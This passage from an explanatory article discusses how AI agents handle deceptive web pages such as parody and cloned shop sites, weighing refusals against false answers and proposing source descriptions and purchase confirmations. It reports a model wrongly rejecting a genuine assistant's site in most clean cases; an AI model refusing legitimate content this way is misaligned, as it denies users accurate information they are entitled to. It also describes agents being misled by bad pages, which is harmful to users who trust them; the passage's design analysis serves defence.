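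Declining too readily also harms honest sites. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, rejected the genuine OpenClaw assistant in most of the clean cases about it. But when the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits stopped declining to answer, they gave more false answers as well as more correct ones. Developers therefore need to measure wrongly rejected pages as well as false answers.

Instead of refusing to answer, an agent can often report what it found and how sure it is. It could tell a voter that a site with jokes about Biden lists his old positions on busing and Iraq, and that his campaign site doesn't mention them. This keeps true information that a refusal would lose, but a short AI summary may not have room for the extra words.

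### Leaving the last check to the user

Showing sources costs a company almost nothing, but people rarely open them. In the Pew study, people clicked on a source cited in an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. In SafeSearch, an LLM rated answers as slightly more helpful with the bad page than without it (92.2 against 91.4 out of 100, with tool calling), so users have little reason to check an answer based on a bad page. Describing the source in the answer, as in "according to a parody site", would inform people who never click, but only if the agent has recognised the parody.

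If the agent asks for confirmation before each purchase, every buyer sees the question. A message that reads "Buy these shoes from Russell & Bromley for £60?" would be useless against a clone of the shop's website, since the user thinks Russell & Bromley is the right shop. The message would need to show something the clone can't control, such as how long its web address has existed or whether the brand's owner links to it.

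The value of this check depends on how common fake shops are. Suppose a check takes time the user values at 20p, catches half of all clones, and prevents a £60 loss each time it catches one. It is worthwhile if more than 1 purchase in 150 would otherwise go to a clone (0.20 / (0.5 × 60) = 0.0067). The risk is surely lower at a shop the user has bought from many times, and people who have to approve every order may stop reading the messages. An agent could therefore ask only when a shop is new to the user or the price is unusually low.

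The same rule would suit donations. Mauldin claimed that some visitors to JoeBiden.info offered him money for Biden's campaign. A supporter who asked an agent to donate would need to know whose account would receive the money, and a confirmation could show this before payment.
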